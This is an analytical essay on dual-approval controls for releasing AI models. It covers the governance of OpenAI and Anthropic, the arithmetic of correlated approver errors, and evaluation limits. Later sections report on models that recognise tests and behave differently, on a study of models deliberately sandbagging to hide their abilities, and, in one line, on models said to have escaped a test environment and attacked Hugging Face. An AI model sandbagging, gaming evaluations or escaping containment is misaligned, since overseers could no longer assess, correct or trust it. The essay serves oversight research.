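Anthropic has a demanding test of independence, but only for outside reviewers. An organisation that reviews its Risk Reports may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Nor may the individual reviewers or anyone above them in their reporting chain, and these people also may not be related to, romantically involved with or living with anyone at the company. OpenAI has similar rules for outsiders, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* has a section on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. No employee could fully pass Anthropic's test, since a salary is a financial interest, but a developer could adapt much of it. An internal approver could disclose her shareholdings and close relationships, and hand over any case involving a former team for some months after leaving that team.

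The two companies also differ in who can change the rules:

| | OpenAI, 2025 framework | Anthropic, usual procedure | Anthropic, if marginal risk is central |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who proposes | Not named | Internal experts draft the Risk Report | Internal experts draft the Risk Report |
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Staff who comment, and usually trusted outsiders | Staff who comment, and usually trusted outsiders |
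| Who decides | The CEO or the CEO's designee | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two, plus the board and the Trust |
| Who can veto | The board can reverse the decision | Apparently either executive | Apparently any of the four |
| Who changes the rules | Leadership, on the group's advice | The board, in consultation with the Trust | The board, in consultation with the Trust |

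The last row matters because a CEO who can rewrite the approval procedure can remove an inconvenient approver without overruling anybody. OpenAI handles changes to its framework like other decisions under it, so leadership has the final word unless the board steps in. At Anthropic, the CEO and the officer propose changes, and the board must approve them.

Other large developers described their approvers more loosely in the frameworks they published in 2025. Microsoft left the final decision to the executive officers responsible for its AI governance programme, or their delegates, who received the test results and a written recommendation. At Meta, a leadership team could approve a model, ask for more testing or require more safeguards. Google DeepMind named several internal councils that could review and approve its response when a model approached a dangerous level of capability. xAI planned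 to make a named "risk owner" responsible for each main area of risk. All of these people worked for the developer, and a term such as "leadership team" doesn't show whether its members also wanted the launch. One advantage of a council over a single executive is that a CEO would have to replace several people to change its view.

### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

An approver depends on the people who prepare the evidence. In August 2026, journalists and OpenAI disagreed about what had happened to the people who did this work at the company. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the first version of the company's rules, quotes OpenAI's description of a dedicated team whose job was to examine the limits of what frontier models could do, run evaluations and synthesise reports. The team therefore prepared the evidence for a decision that others made.

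The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) reported that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biological risk and for cybersecurity. Nobody appeared to have lost a job. OpenAI called the change streamlining ahead of a stock market listing. The change came weeks after the company's models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

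OpenAI denied the central claim the next day. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin's publication, The Next Web. The spokesperson said the company's research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Next Web added the denial to its article and admitted that it should have asked for comment before publishing. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

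As Constantin notes, nobody disputes that different senior people are now responsible for different risks. The two sides disagree about whether those people still form a team, which is a narrower dispute than the headlines suggest.

Segregation of duties depends less on the name than on what else these leaders do. If the person who assesses a model's hacking ability also has to improve it, that person holds two duties that need an extra check between them. If the assessors work only on risk and report to the head of safety, they are at least outside the group trying to improve that ability. OpenAI's statement supports the second arrangement, but a "research leader" for cybersecurity could be assessing hacking ability, improving it, or both.

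Dividing the work by subject also creates a risk, because some dangers involve more than one subject. In an example from OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model that is good at hacking and can work alone for long periods might get past the company's monitoring, and OpenAI could then lose its ability to track every other risk. A cybersecurity specialist and an autonomy specialist could each write an accurate report and still miss this. Either the head of safety or the Safety Advisory Group has to read both reports together, and the approver should know who did.

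### Builders know the model best

Many engineers would object that an independent approver will know too little about the model. The people who trained it have watched it for months and know which test results look strange, which failures they have fixed and which safeguards they only hope will work. An outsider who has only a summary may approve a dangerous model because the report looks tidy, or refuse a safe one because a graph looks alarming.

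The objection is much stronger for models than for payments, since nobody can judge a test of biological weapons knowledge without knowing some biology. Anthropic's experience with missing elicitation techniques also supports it, since those gaps would mean little to someone who had never tested a model.

The people who know a model best do not need to have the final say on it, however. Builders can brief the approver, answer questions and add written comments to the assessment. Like a controller reviewing an accounting estimate, the approver only needs to know enough to challenge the builders' reasoning.

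Builders' knowledge also comes with a bias. A team that has spent a month fixing a dangerous behaviour will want to believe the fix works, and it has probably been testing for the failures it already expected. A competent researcher from another project is more likely to ask about others.

Few people can fill that researcher's role. A large developer can appoint people who have trained models before but did not work on this one, and rotate them. However, someone who leaves after a year takes her experience with her, and someone who expects to return to a product team may not want to annoy it. Longer terms, with a guaranteed job of similar rank afterwards, would reduce both problems. In a field with only three or four experts, the approver may have to rely on the person who designed the test. She should at least ask another expert to argue against the conclusion, and record that the evidence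 came from a single source.

### Two signatures can mean that nobody is responsible

Adding an approver can make everyone else less careful. An engineer may leave a doubtful result in the report, assuming the approver will notice it, while the approver assumes the engineers would not send her a model they doubted. After an accident, each can point to the other's signature. At Barings, several groups could have stopped Leeson, but none did.

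OpenAI's rules are better on this point than they first appear, because one identifiable person accepts the residual risk and no committee can dilute that responsibility. A developer that replaced the CEO with a panel of seven approvers might well make a worse decision and have nobody to answer for it.

The usual remedy in accounting is to make sure that people are not all signing for the same thing. For a model release, the sheet could look like this:

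| Who signs | What the signature confirms |
| --- | --- |
| The person who proposes the release | This is the exact model, for these users, and the reports include every relevant test run |
| The author of the assessment | The evidence supports the stated conclusions, and the report lists what it cannot show |
| The approver | The residual risk is acceptable, for the reasons given |

If something goes wrong, investigators can find out which statement was false or careless. The proposer is responsible for a missing test run, and an approver who accepted a risk clearly described in the report cannot blame its author.

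Anthropic's CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer currently decide the same questions together, which makes it harder to tell who was responsible for what. The company could instead have the officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and the CEO decide whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Either could stop the release. This division would require little extra work, because Risk Reports already have to explain whether, and why, the benefits justify the risks. It would also let the officer refuse on the evidence alone, without having to argue with the CEO about revenue.

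### The chief executive is above both

The hardest objection to answer is that the maker and the checker usually have the same boss. A CEO who wants a launch can promote the builders, replace the approver and set the budget for both. The July 2025 change to Grok's instructions raised the same problem.

Banks make management override harder, though not impossible, by taking some decisions about the checker away from the CEO. An AI developer could do the same by having a board committee appoint the approver for a fixed term, set her pay and decide whether to dismiss her. She would need her own budget and staff, and the right to speak to the committee without the CEO present. The CEO could still refuse a release but could not approve one alone.

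This arrangement deliberately treats refusals and releases differently because a mistaken release by the CEO may do damage that the company can't undo. If the approver wrongly refuses a model, the company loses time and money but can still release it next month. An approver with a veto may be too cautious, because people will blame her for a disaster but give her little credit for a useful product. She should therefore have to state in writing what evidence would change her mind, and the board should be able to hear an appeal.

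Anthropic's policy includes recommendations for the whole industry on models that could automate much of AI research. One is to have controls or monitoring that would keep insiders, including the CEO, from getting around the rules on how the company uses such models. This recommendation concerns misuse inside the company rather than release decisions, and Anthropic does not promise to follow all of its industry-wide recommendations on its own. But a CEO whom the company would not trust with unrestricted use of a model should probably not be able to release it alone either.

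Boards have limits too. Directors work part-time, depend on management for most of their information and may owe their seats to the CEO. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, which should give its members some distance from sales. But a board's formal authority may not hold in a serious conflict with management. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the CEO, Sam Altman. Within a week he was reinstated, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

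The approver's job is therefore better placed under a board committee than under the CEO, though it isn't safe there either. The committee works best when it handles small, routine matters, such as renewing the approver's term or reading a refusal, long before anyone has to choose between the approver and the CEO. If the board first hears of the approver's doubts just before a launch, it has to make that choice with little information and under heavy pressure.

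## Work out how much protection a second approver adds

Suppose a developer requires consent from two approvers who both pass the six tests. A flawed model can reach users only if both approvers miss the flaw. If each misses one serious flaw in ten, the developer can multiply the two rates only if the approvers' mistakes are independent, in which case one serious flaw in a hundred will get past both.

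### The chance that both approvers miss a fault

Let p be the probability that one approver misses a fault serious enough to justify a refusal. Score each approver 1 for missing the fault and 0 for catching it, so that each score has an average of p and a variance of p(1 − p). The correlation between the two scores, r, compares how often the approvers miss a fault together with how often two unrelated approvers would:

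r = [P(both miss) − p²] / [p(1 − p)]

Rearranging this gives the figure the developer needs:

P(both miss) = p² + r·p(1 − p)

The term p² is the share of faults that both approvers would miss if their errors were independent. The rest comes from correlated error, meaning mistakes that two checkers are likely to make together because they share information, methods or incentives. If each approver misses 10% of faults, p² is 1% and p(1 − p) is 9%. A correlation of 0.5 adds half of that 9% to the 1%, so 5.5% of faults get past both approvers.

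By the same formula, the second approver catches a share (1 − p)(1 − r) of the faults that the first approver missed.

| Correlation | Both approvers miss | Share of the first approver's misses that the second catches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 18% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

Two careful approvers can easily reach a correlation of about 0.5 between their misses. Imagine 100 faults, 5 of which leave no trace in the evidence that the approvers receive. Each approver misses those 5 and, independently, 5 of the other 95, so each misses 10%, as before. Together, they let through those same 5 and, on average, about 0.26 of the others, which gives a correlation of 0.47. A third approver with the same evidence would catch most of that 0.26, but even ten approvers would miss the 5 that leave no trace. Approvers of a model usually rely on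 the same evaluations, so a new source of evidence may help more than another approver.

A less skilled second approver can also add more protection than a better one if their mistakes are more independent of the first approver's. Suppose the first approver misses 10% of faults. A second approver who misses 20%, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the first's, leaves 2% of faults undetected. One who misses 10%, but whose mistakes have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's, leaves 5.5%. This is an argument for choosing the second approver from a different part of the company, even if the best-qualified candidate works alongside the first.

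### Two approvers also refuse more sound models

Approvers also wrongly refuse some sound models. If each refuses 5% of them, a sound model has a 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%, chance of getting both approvals. Together, the two approvers refuse 9.75% of sound models, nearly twice as many as one would alone.

Sah and Stiglitz (1986) analysed this problem for organisations in general in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*. People sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones, and the way an organisation combines their judgements affects which of these mistakes it makes. They compared hierarchies, in which each person in turn must approve a project, with polyarchies, in which any one person can accept it. In *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) added committees and looked for the best committee size and number of required votes, given that each extra evaluation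 has a cost.

With the error rates used above, and assuming independent mistakes, the main options compare like this:

| Rule | Flawed models approved | Sound models refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One approver | 10% | 5% |
| Two approvers, both must consent | 1% | 9.75% |
| Two approvers, either can consent | 19% | 0.25% |
| Three approvers, two must consent | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| Three approvers, all must consent | 0.1% | 14.3% |

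A developer could adopt the "either can consent" rule by accident. If a company keeps a pool of approvers and lets the proposer take a refused model to another one, a single lenient approver is enough to get the model approved. A refusal should therefore still apply to the release when a different approver is on duty.

Requiring two votes out of three leads to fewer mistakes of both kinds than relying on a single approver, but the company has to pay for three thorough reviews and find three people able to do them. The rule also lets through nearly three times as many flawed models as requiring two approvers to agree. That higher rate seems acceptable for a change the company can reverse, but less acceptable for publishing weights.

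A second approver is more worthwhile when flaws are more common and more harmful. Suppose 5 of every 100 proposed releases have a serious flaw. Adding a second, independent approver prevents 0.45 flawed releases and causes about 4.5 more wrong refusals, or about ten wrong refusals for each flawed release prevented. This is worthwhile if a wrong refusal means a month's delay and a flawed release could help someone build a weapon. If only one release in 100 has a flaw, the ratio rises to about 52 to one, which is hard to justify for small changes that do little damage. Banks face the same choice, and Kayhan suggests that customers limit the number of approval requests by requiring a checker only for certain types or values of payment.

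### Three people and one misunderstanding at Citibank

In August 2020 Citibank, which administered a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, accidentally sent Revlon's lenders nearly $900 million. It had meant to send about $7.8 million in interest. The rest was principal that Revlon did not have to repay until 2023, and it came from Citibank's own money.

The trial judge, Jesse Furman, described what happened in his February 2021 opinion. Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, had no easy way to send only this interest. Staff had to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, then divert the principal to an internal account so that it stayed at the bank. The bank's manual told them to enter the internal account in three fields, but they entered it only in the one labelled "principal".

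Citibank had a stricter rule than dual approval. Under its "six-eye" procedure, a maker and a checker, who both worked for a contractor in India, needed the consent of a senior Citibank manager in Delaware. All three believed that the one field was enough. The manager gave his approval based on an email stating that the principal was going to the internal account. Flexcube then displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, but the staff expected interest to leave, and the warning did not give an amount.

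These three people might well have caught each other's typing errors. But they all held the same belief about the software, so for this fault the correlation between their errors was effectively 1, and a fourth person who shared that belief would have approved the payment too. A different kind of check, comparing the total leaving the bank with the $7.8 million it owed, would probably have revealed the problem even to someone who knew nothing about Flexcube's fields.

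Staff discovered the mistake the next day through Citibank's detective controls, but the bank then spent two years in court over the money. According to the law firm Choate (2022), lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, while others refused to return more than $500 million and won in the trial court. The Second Circuit overturned that judgment in September 2022 (*Citibank v. Brigade*, 2022).

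### What happens when people double-check

The formula takes p as given, but people may work less carefully when they know somebody else will check or has already checked. Hospitals are a good place to look for this effect because many require two nurses to verify a dose of medicine.

In 2016, observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses. For 3,563 of these, hospital policy required an independent double-check, in which the second nurse verifies the order, the calculation and the prepared medicine without hearing the first nurse's answers. The policy explained the procedure in detail and included a flow chart. Nurses did an independent check for 36 doses, or 1%. For another 3,296 they did a primed check, in which the first nurse tells the second some of what she is supposed to verify, such as the name of the drug.

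A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the observers' notes with the patients' charts. Where policy required a double-check, there were 72 errors per 100 doses with one and 71 without. An error was any departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. After adjustment for differences between patients, nurses and circumstances, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the uncertainty range was from 35% lower to 21% higher. The data therefore don't rule out a useful benefit, and they include too few independent checks to tell us much about those. The checking nurses' time cost the hospital an estimated A$2.7 million a year.

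The result was better when double-checking was optional. Nurses double-checked 416 of the 1,577 doses for which policy did not require it, and these had 29 errors per 100 doses, compared with 37 for the rest. Perhaps nurses check more carefully when they have a real doubt, but the doses they chose to check may have differed from the rest in other ways.

Simulations offer slightly more encouraging evidence that a second check helps, but equally discouraging evidence about how well staff carry it out. When researchers planted errors in a simulated case and randomly assigned pairs of nurses to single-check or double-check, 7 of 21 double-checking pairs noticed the errors, against 2 of 22 single-checking pairs. In the simulation described in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, from 2025, hospital staff performed a median of one of the seven steps in a double-check. A hospital's records may not reveal this.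 *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a 2026 review, points out that documenting a check does not mean that the second nurse did it independently.

A release report that opens with the conclusion that the model is safe primes its approver in much the same way. The developer can send her the test results first and ask for her conclusions before showing her the author's. With two approvers, each should write down a conclusion before they talk. Anthropic's two executives work from the same documents, so any gap in them would affect both. Splitting the questions between them would leave only one checker per question, and the joint-miss formula would no longer apply. The most dangerous assumptions in a report probably deserve two independent readings anyway.

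Laboratory experiments can separate priming from effort. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) had participants search 320 mammogram-like images for a rare letter E. People working alone found 39.8% of the targets. In the first experiment, the second inspector could not see the first one's marks, and pairs found 70.9%. Two independent people with the solo group's error rate would find about 64%. The pairs beat that figure because each member found somewhat more targets than the solo inspectors did, though this difference could be chance. The pairs also raised more false alarms, an average of 3.0 compared with 1.6, which is roughly what we would expect from the arithmetic of wrong refusals.

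In Cymek's second experiment, the second inspectors saw marks supposedly made by a very reliable partner. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for the first inspectors. The evidence here for social loafing, or reduced effort in a team, is mixed, because the second inspectors were not significantly quicker than people working alone. When the marks stopped appearing in the last part, pairs still found 67% of the targets and solo inspectors 36%. Loafing was clearer in an earlier experiment on chemical production that Cymek reviews, in which participants had other tasks to do at the same time, as approvers at an AI developer are likely to have.

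Time spent is a poor measure of care, though. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked 42 students to look for defects on circuit boards. Some worked alone, and others checked boards that a robot had supposedly inspected first. The robot's marks were right for three-quarters of the session, and then it missed five defects. Students working after the robot found 3.3 of the five on average, and those working alone found 4.2. Both groups spent about the same time, looked at almost all of each board and rated their effort equally highly. The sample was small, but the result suggests that a developer's approver may miss more problems in a report if software has read it first, and that hours of review don't prove the review was thorough.

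### When both approvers want the same thing

The analysis so far assumes that both approvers are trying to find faults. Banks also use dual approval to guard against people who are trying to hide them. The usual argument is that a thief would then need an accomplice. Experiments on bribery have tested whether requiring two officials makes corruption rarer, and the results are discouraging.

Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, had 192 participants in Munich play bribers and officials for ten rounds. A briber could send money to an official, who could reject it, keep it and do nothing, or keep it and return a favour that harmed outsiders. With one official deciding, corrupt deals succeeded 25% of the time. Two officials deciding independently, each able to veto the deal, should have cut the rate to about 6%. Instead, it rose to 47% when each official received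 as much as a single official would have, and to 42% when they split the bribe.

The officials had a veto but seldom used it to stop a deal that paid them both. When they disagreed twice, they could exchange messages for a minute, and they mostly made arguments about profit. Schikora concludes that pairs were better than individuals at working out that returning favours would keep the bribes coming.

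Other experiments had less consistent results. *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Bühren, Li and colleagues, 2015) also found that groups were more corrupt than individuals, both in paying bribes and in receiving them. *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) applied the two-person requirement to the briber instead. This made no difference in a single round but reduced bribes when the game was repeated. Schikora's participants also faced no risk of losing a job or going to prison, so the numbers should not be applied to a bank. The experiments do show that a veto is weak protection when the people who hold it gain from agreeing and can discuss the decision.

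Unlike Schikora's officials, a dishonest bank clerk has to find a colleague willing to cheat, without approaching an honest one who would report her, and then trust her accomplice not to take all the money. *Trust and Trustworthiness in the Villain’s Dilemma* (Andrighetto, Angelovski and colleagues, 2024) studied both problems with a game in which participants could cheat the experimenter together and could also betray each other. Dishonest partnerships worked better when everyone could see how the whole group had behaved before. With less information, participants betrayed each other more and collaborated poorly.

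Many people do collude outside the laboratory. Andrighetto and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of fraud examiners in which 51.4% of internal frauds involved more than one person, and an analysis by the accounting firm KPMG in which 62% of 750 fraudsters had colluded. Both cover only discovered frauds, so they can't show how many people gave up for lack of a partner. In KPMG's analysis, colluders tended to be more senior and to have worked at the company longer than those who acted alone.

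A company can discourage collusion by making partners harder to find and less reliable. It can assign approvers at random, so that a proposer does not know whom to approach, and rotate them before close loyalties form. It can put them under different managers, and protect and reward anyone who reports being asked to collude. It should also limit who sees each approver's record of refusals, which is useful to the board but would help a proposer find the most lenient approver.

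In AI development, approvers are more likely to collude tacitly than by secret agreement. Two approvers who both own shares in the company, and whose colleagues have worked all year for the launch, can let a weak test through if each decides not to press the point. Random assignment does little about this if everyone in the pool has the same incentives, so at least one approver should have different ones.

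### A clean record over 20 releases proves little

Ideally, a developer would measure p and r instead of assuming them. A bank can come reasonably close to measuring them because it handles many similar payments and eventually hears about most of the bad ones, but an AI developer might make only a few major releases a year.

Suppose that 20 releases have gone out and none has caused a serious failure. If the true failure rate per release is f, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − f)²⁰. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the record at 95% confidence, set this chance equal to 5% and solve for f:

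f = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%

With no failures in 10,000 payments, the same calculation gives about 0.03%. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a quick approximation. To bring the bound down to 1%, a developer would need 299 releases without a failure, which would take about 50 years at six a year. By then the first releases would be very weak evidence about the latest ones, and even over 20 releases the models, tests and approvers will have changed.

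The 14% figure is also too low as a limit on how often both approvers miss a serious flaw, because it describes the whole process. Most of the 20 models may have been sound, and anybody could have approved those safely. If only two had a serious flaw and the approvers caught both, their joint miss rate could still be as high as 78% at the same level of confidence. If a bank's approvers caught all 100 bad payments among 10,000, the bank could put their joint miss rate below 3%.

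Correlation is even harder to estimate, because it depends on the rare cases in which both approvers fail. With p at 10%, independent approvers would together miss one flawed model in 100, while approvers with a correlation of 0.5 would miss between five and six. To tell these cases apart, a developer would have to propose many dozens of flawed models for release, which would be a more serious problem than not knowing the correlation.

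Airports partly solve this problem by having baggage scanners sometimes insert a false image of a weapon into the scan of a real bag. One reason is that people often miss things they rarely find. A developer could similarly plant errors in the reports it gives approvers, for example by swapping two results, leaving out a failed test run or describing a safeguard that the model does not have. Someone outside the approval process would keep a list of these errors and correct them before the final decision.

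If each approver missed 4 of 40 planted faults, including 2 that both missed, the joint miss rate would be 5% and the correlation between their misses about 0.44. These estimates are rough, since 2 joint misses in 40 are compatible with a true joint rate anywhere from under 1% to about 17%, but they are still much more informative than 20 quiet releases.

The approvers' notes can provide another estimate. Suppose one approver lists 20 problems with a report and the other, working separately, lists 15, with 12 on both lists. The second approver found 12 of the first one's 20, or 60%. If her 15 problems are also 60% of all the problems in the report, there are 25 in total. Together they found 23, so they missed about two. If the approvers tend to overlook the same things, this method will underestimate how many they missed.

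Planted faults have a similar weakness, because they test approvers only on mistakes that somebody at the company has thought of. An approver could find all 40 and still miss a dangerous ability that none of the evaluations had revealed.

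## What approvers can verify in a payment record and cannot verify in a model evaluation

An approver who is independent, competent and free to refuse can still have nothing to check the evidence against. The finance manager in the $2 million payment rarely has this problem, because several other people have already recorded the facts she needs.

### A three-way match with numbers

Suppose the $2 million invoice covers 400 machine parts at $5,000 each. The manufacturer's software compares three records:

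| Record | Who wrote it | Parts | Price each | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purchase order | The buying department | 400 | $5,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Delivery record | The warehouse | 380 | Not recorded | $1,900,000 at the ordered price |
| Invoice | The supplier | 400 | $5,000 | $2,000,000 |

The price is right, but the supplier has charged for 20 parts that the warehouse did not receive. They account for $100,000, or 5% of the invoice. If the company allows differences of up to 1%, the software blocks the invoice and the payables manager calls the supplier. She may learn that the missing parts are on a later truck, and arrange to pay only $1.9 million now.

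Five properties of the payment make this check easy. The payment has a definite payee and amount. People with different jobs at two companies wrote the three documents, so one person's mistake rarely appears in all of them. The supplier keeps its own books and will complain if the manufacturer pays too little. The ledger is complete or nearly complete, because a payment missing from it will appear on the bank statement. Finally, anyone who repeats the subtraction will get the same result, $100,000.

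A three-way match can't tell the finance manager whether the factory needed 400 parts or whether they will last. She leaves those questions to the engineers. The approver of a model release has to answer questions of that kind, usually with something weaker in place of each property:

| In a payment | In a model evaluation |
| --- | --- |
| A definite payee and amount | A threshold such as "meaningful" help to a novice |
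| An order and a delivery record to match with the invoice | An answer key, which may be wrong or which the model may have seen |
| A supplier and a bank with their own books | No outside record of what the model can do |
| A complete ledger | A sample of attempts under chosen conditions |
| The same result whoever looks | A score that varies with the settings, the judge and perhaps the model's guess that it is in a test |

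### No independent ledger of ability

Everyone, including the developer, learns what a model can do by testing it. If two evaluators both get a low score, the model may be weak, or both may have used a poor prompt.

Success in an evaluation is much better evidence of a model's abilities than failure is of their absence. A model that breaks into a well-defended test network has the ability to do so, but one that fails may only have lacked a tool, a hint or enough time. OpenAI treats a single result as a lower bound on what a model can do, and has sometimes assumed that a model had crossed a capability threshold because the company could not rule it out.

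*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with far larger token budgets than usual. The token budget is one aspect of elicitation, and it limits how much text a model can read and write while working on a task. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores by 11.7 percentage points on average. A much larger increase added 0.3 points on a medical benchmark.

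All ten models that the institute tested on 71 hacking exercises were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so even these results are lower bounds. McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually made better use of large budgets. A developer that gives this year's model the same budget as last year's may therefore underestimate how much more the new model can do.

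Budgets can matter even more for a single task. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), an AI agent with a budget of 115,000 output tokens completed 1 of 48 attempts at building simulations. With double the budget, it completed 32 of 62. On the smaller budget, it had run out of tokens before writing anything. An approver who saw only the first result could reasonably have concluded that the model was almost useless for this work.

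Approvers can protect themselves by asking for scores at several budgets. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the report should not describe it as the model's limit. A score that has leveled off is more reassuring, but the model might still improve with better tools or a different prompt.

### What 0 successes in 50 attempts can show

Suppose a model fails a dangerous task in all 50 attempts. By the calculation used earlier for releases without a failure, its true success rate could still be as high as 5.8%, at 95% confidence. Much lower rates are compatible with the result too, and some of them would matter a great deal for a model that people use a million times:

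| True success rate | Chance of 0 successes in 50 | Expected successes in 1 million attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.8% | 5% | 58,000 |
| 1% | 61% | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 100 |

Very few of a million uses would be attempts at this task. If one use in 10,000 is, there will be 100 attempts, and the expected number of successes ranges from 5.8 at the top of the table to 0.01 at the bottom. The approver therefore needs an estimate of how many people will try, which no test of the model can provide.

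The result is less reassuring when users can try repeatedly. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one success, although they also have to recognise it. To lower the upper bound to one success in a million attempts, the developer would need about 3 million failures in a row.

This assumes that the 50 attempts were independent and resembled real use. They may have been five attempts at each of ten similar problems. If the same missing tool caused every failure, the 50 attempts provide little more evidence than one would.

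### Models can often recognise a test

An invoice stays the same whether or not an accountant is reading it, but a model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently during the test. Its good behaviour there is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked it to label each as a test or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from each kind of traditional evaluation as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The clues were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions.

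The experiment measured whether the model could recognise an evaluation when asked. It mentioned being in one much less often without prompting. In tests of whether it would deceive people or cheat, its written reasoning mentioned being in an evaluation in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.018% in real conversations.

The evidence that awareness of being tested changes behaviour is less clear. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots in simulation, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others, though the most obvious dangers may have made the model both suspicious and careful. The paper also found that suspecting a test had no systematic influence on outcomes. In one episode, a model poured after considering that it might be expected to refuse and deciding that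 it was probably expected to pour.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) points out that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. More realistic tests would help only up to a point. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that many risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that developers probably do not yet give to models. A model given such a task therefore has good reason to suspect a test.

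*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes that evaluators narrow their claims when a model's behaviour may differ between tests and deployment. An evaluator could report that the model refused 98% of harmful requests in tests that it usually recognised as tests, rather than that it refuses 98% of harmful requests. The narrower claim is less useful for a launch announcement, but the evaluator can honestly sign it.

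### Finding models that hide their abilities

Sandbagging is harder to deal with, since a model that deliberately performs below its ability may look like a weak one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether skilled evaluators could tell the two apart. One team prepared five models, two of which hid some of their abilities, and gave them to a second team.

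The second team spent up to 160 person-hours and classified one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly classified all three honest ones as sandbagging. It then got up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models, and classified two correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average.

More encouragingly, training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question consistently brought out its full ability. The same training sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. An approver can accept that uncertainty because she mainly needs to know what the model can do. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models this way to remove possible sandbagging, and an approver could require it before accepting the final scores.

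The experiment involved only one team of detectors, and the researchers had trained the models to underperform, so an approver can't use it to estimate how often ordinary models sandbag. The training might also work less well on models that hid their abilities to serve goals of their own.

### Wrong answer keys and leaked questions

The manufacturer checks an invoice against an order it wrote itself, whereas evaluators check a model's answers against a key that can be wrong. In 2024, OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, by removing flawed problems from a larger set. Three experts reviewed each problem, but OpenAI later found errors in the key.

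OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that an OpenAI model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%), or about 16% of the full set. The most common flaw was a test that rejected correct solutions because they did not match some detail of the original programmer's work, such as a function name.

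The models had also been trained on some of the problems, which researchers call contamination. OpenAI used one model to probe three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for signs of this. For some tasks, all three could reproduce an original solution or the exact wording of a problem. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its reasoning referred to a software release note, recalled from training, that contained a detail the problem left out.

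Contamination raises a model's benchmark score, and tests that reject correct solutions lower it. An approver who sees a score of 80% on a benchmark with both flaws cannot tell whether the true figure is higher or lower.

OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were broken, sound tasks could contribute at most 70 percentage points to the 80.3% score, so at least 10 points came from broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had tests so weak that incomplete solutions could pass.

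Broken tasks also make it harder to interpret a flat curve. McFadyen and colleagues found that nearly doubling the token budget on SWE-Bench Pro added only 0.3 percentage points to the score. The models may have reached the limit of their ability, or many of the remaining tasks may have had tests that rejected good solutions.

Programming is probably one of the easier subjects to audit, because many engineers can read and run the code. Far fewer people can check the answer key for a test of expert knowledge about dangerous viruses, and a developer has good reasons not to publish that key.

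### A good score may not measure the harm

Even if the answer key is correct, the model has never seen the questions and it performs as well as it can, the approver still has to decide whether the score is evidence about the harm she is worried about. Researchers call this the test's validity.

Biology provides the clearest example. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that the leading model scored 43.8% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting in virology, while virologists answering questions in their own fields scored 22.1%. This suggests that a model could greatly help an amateur.

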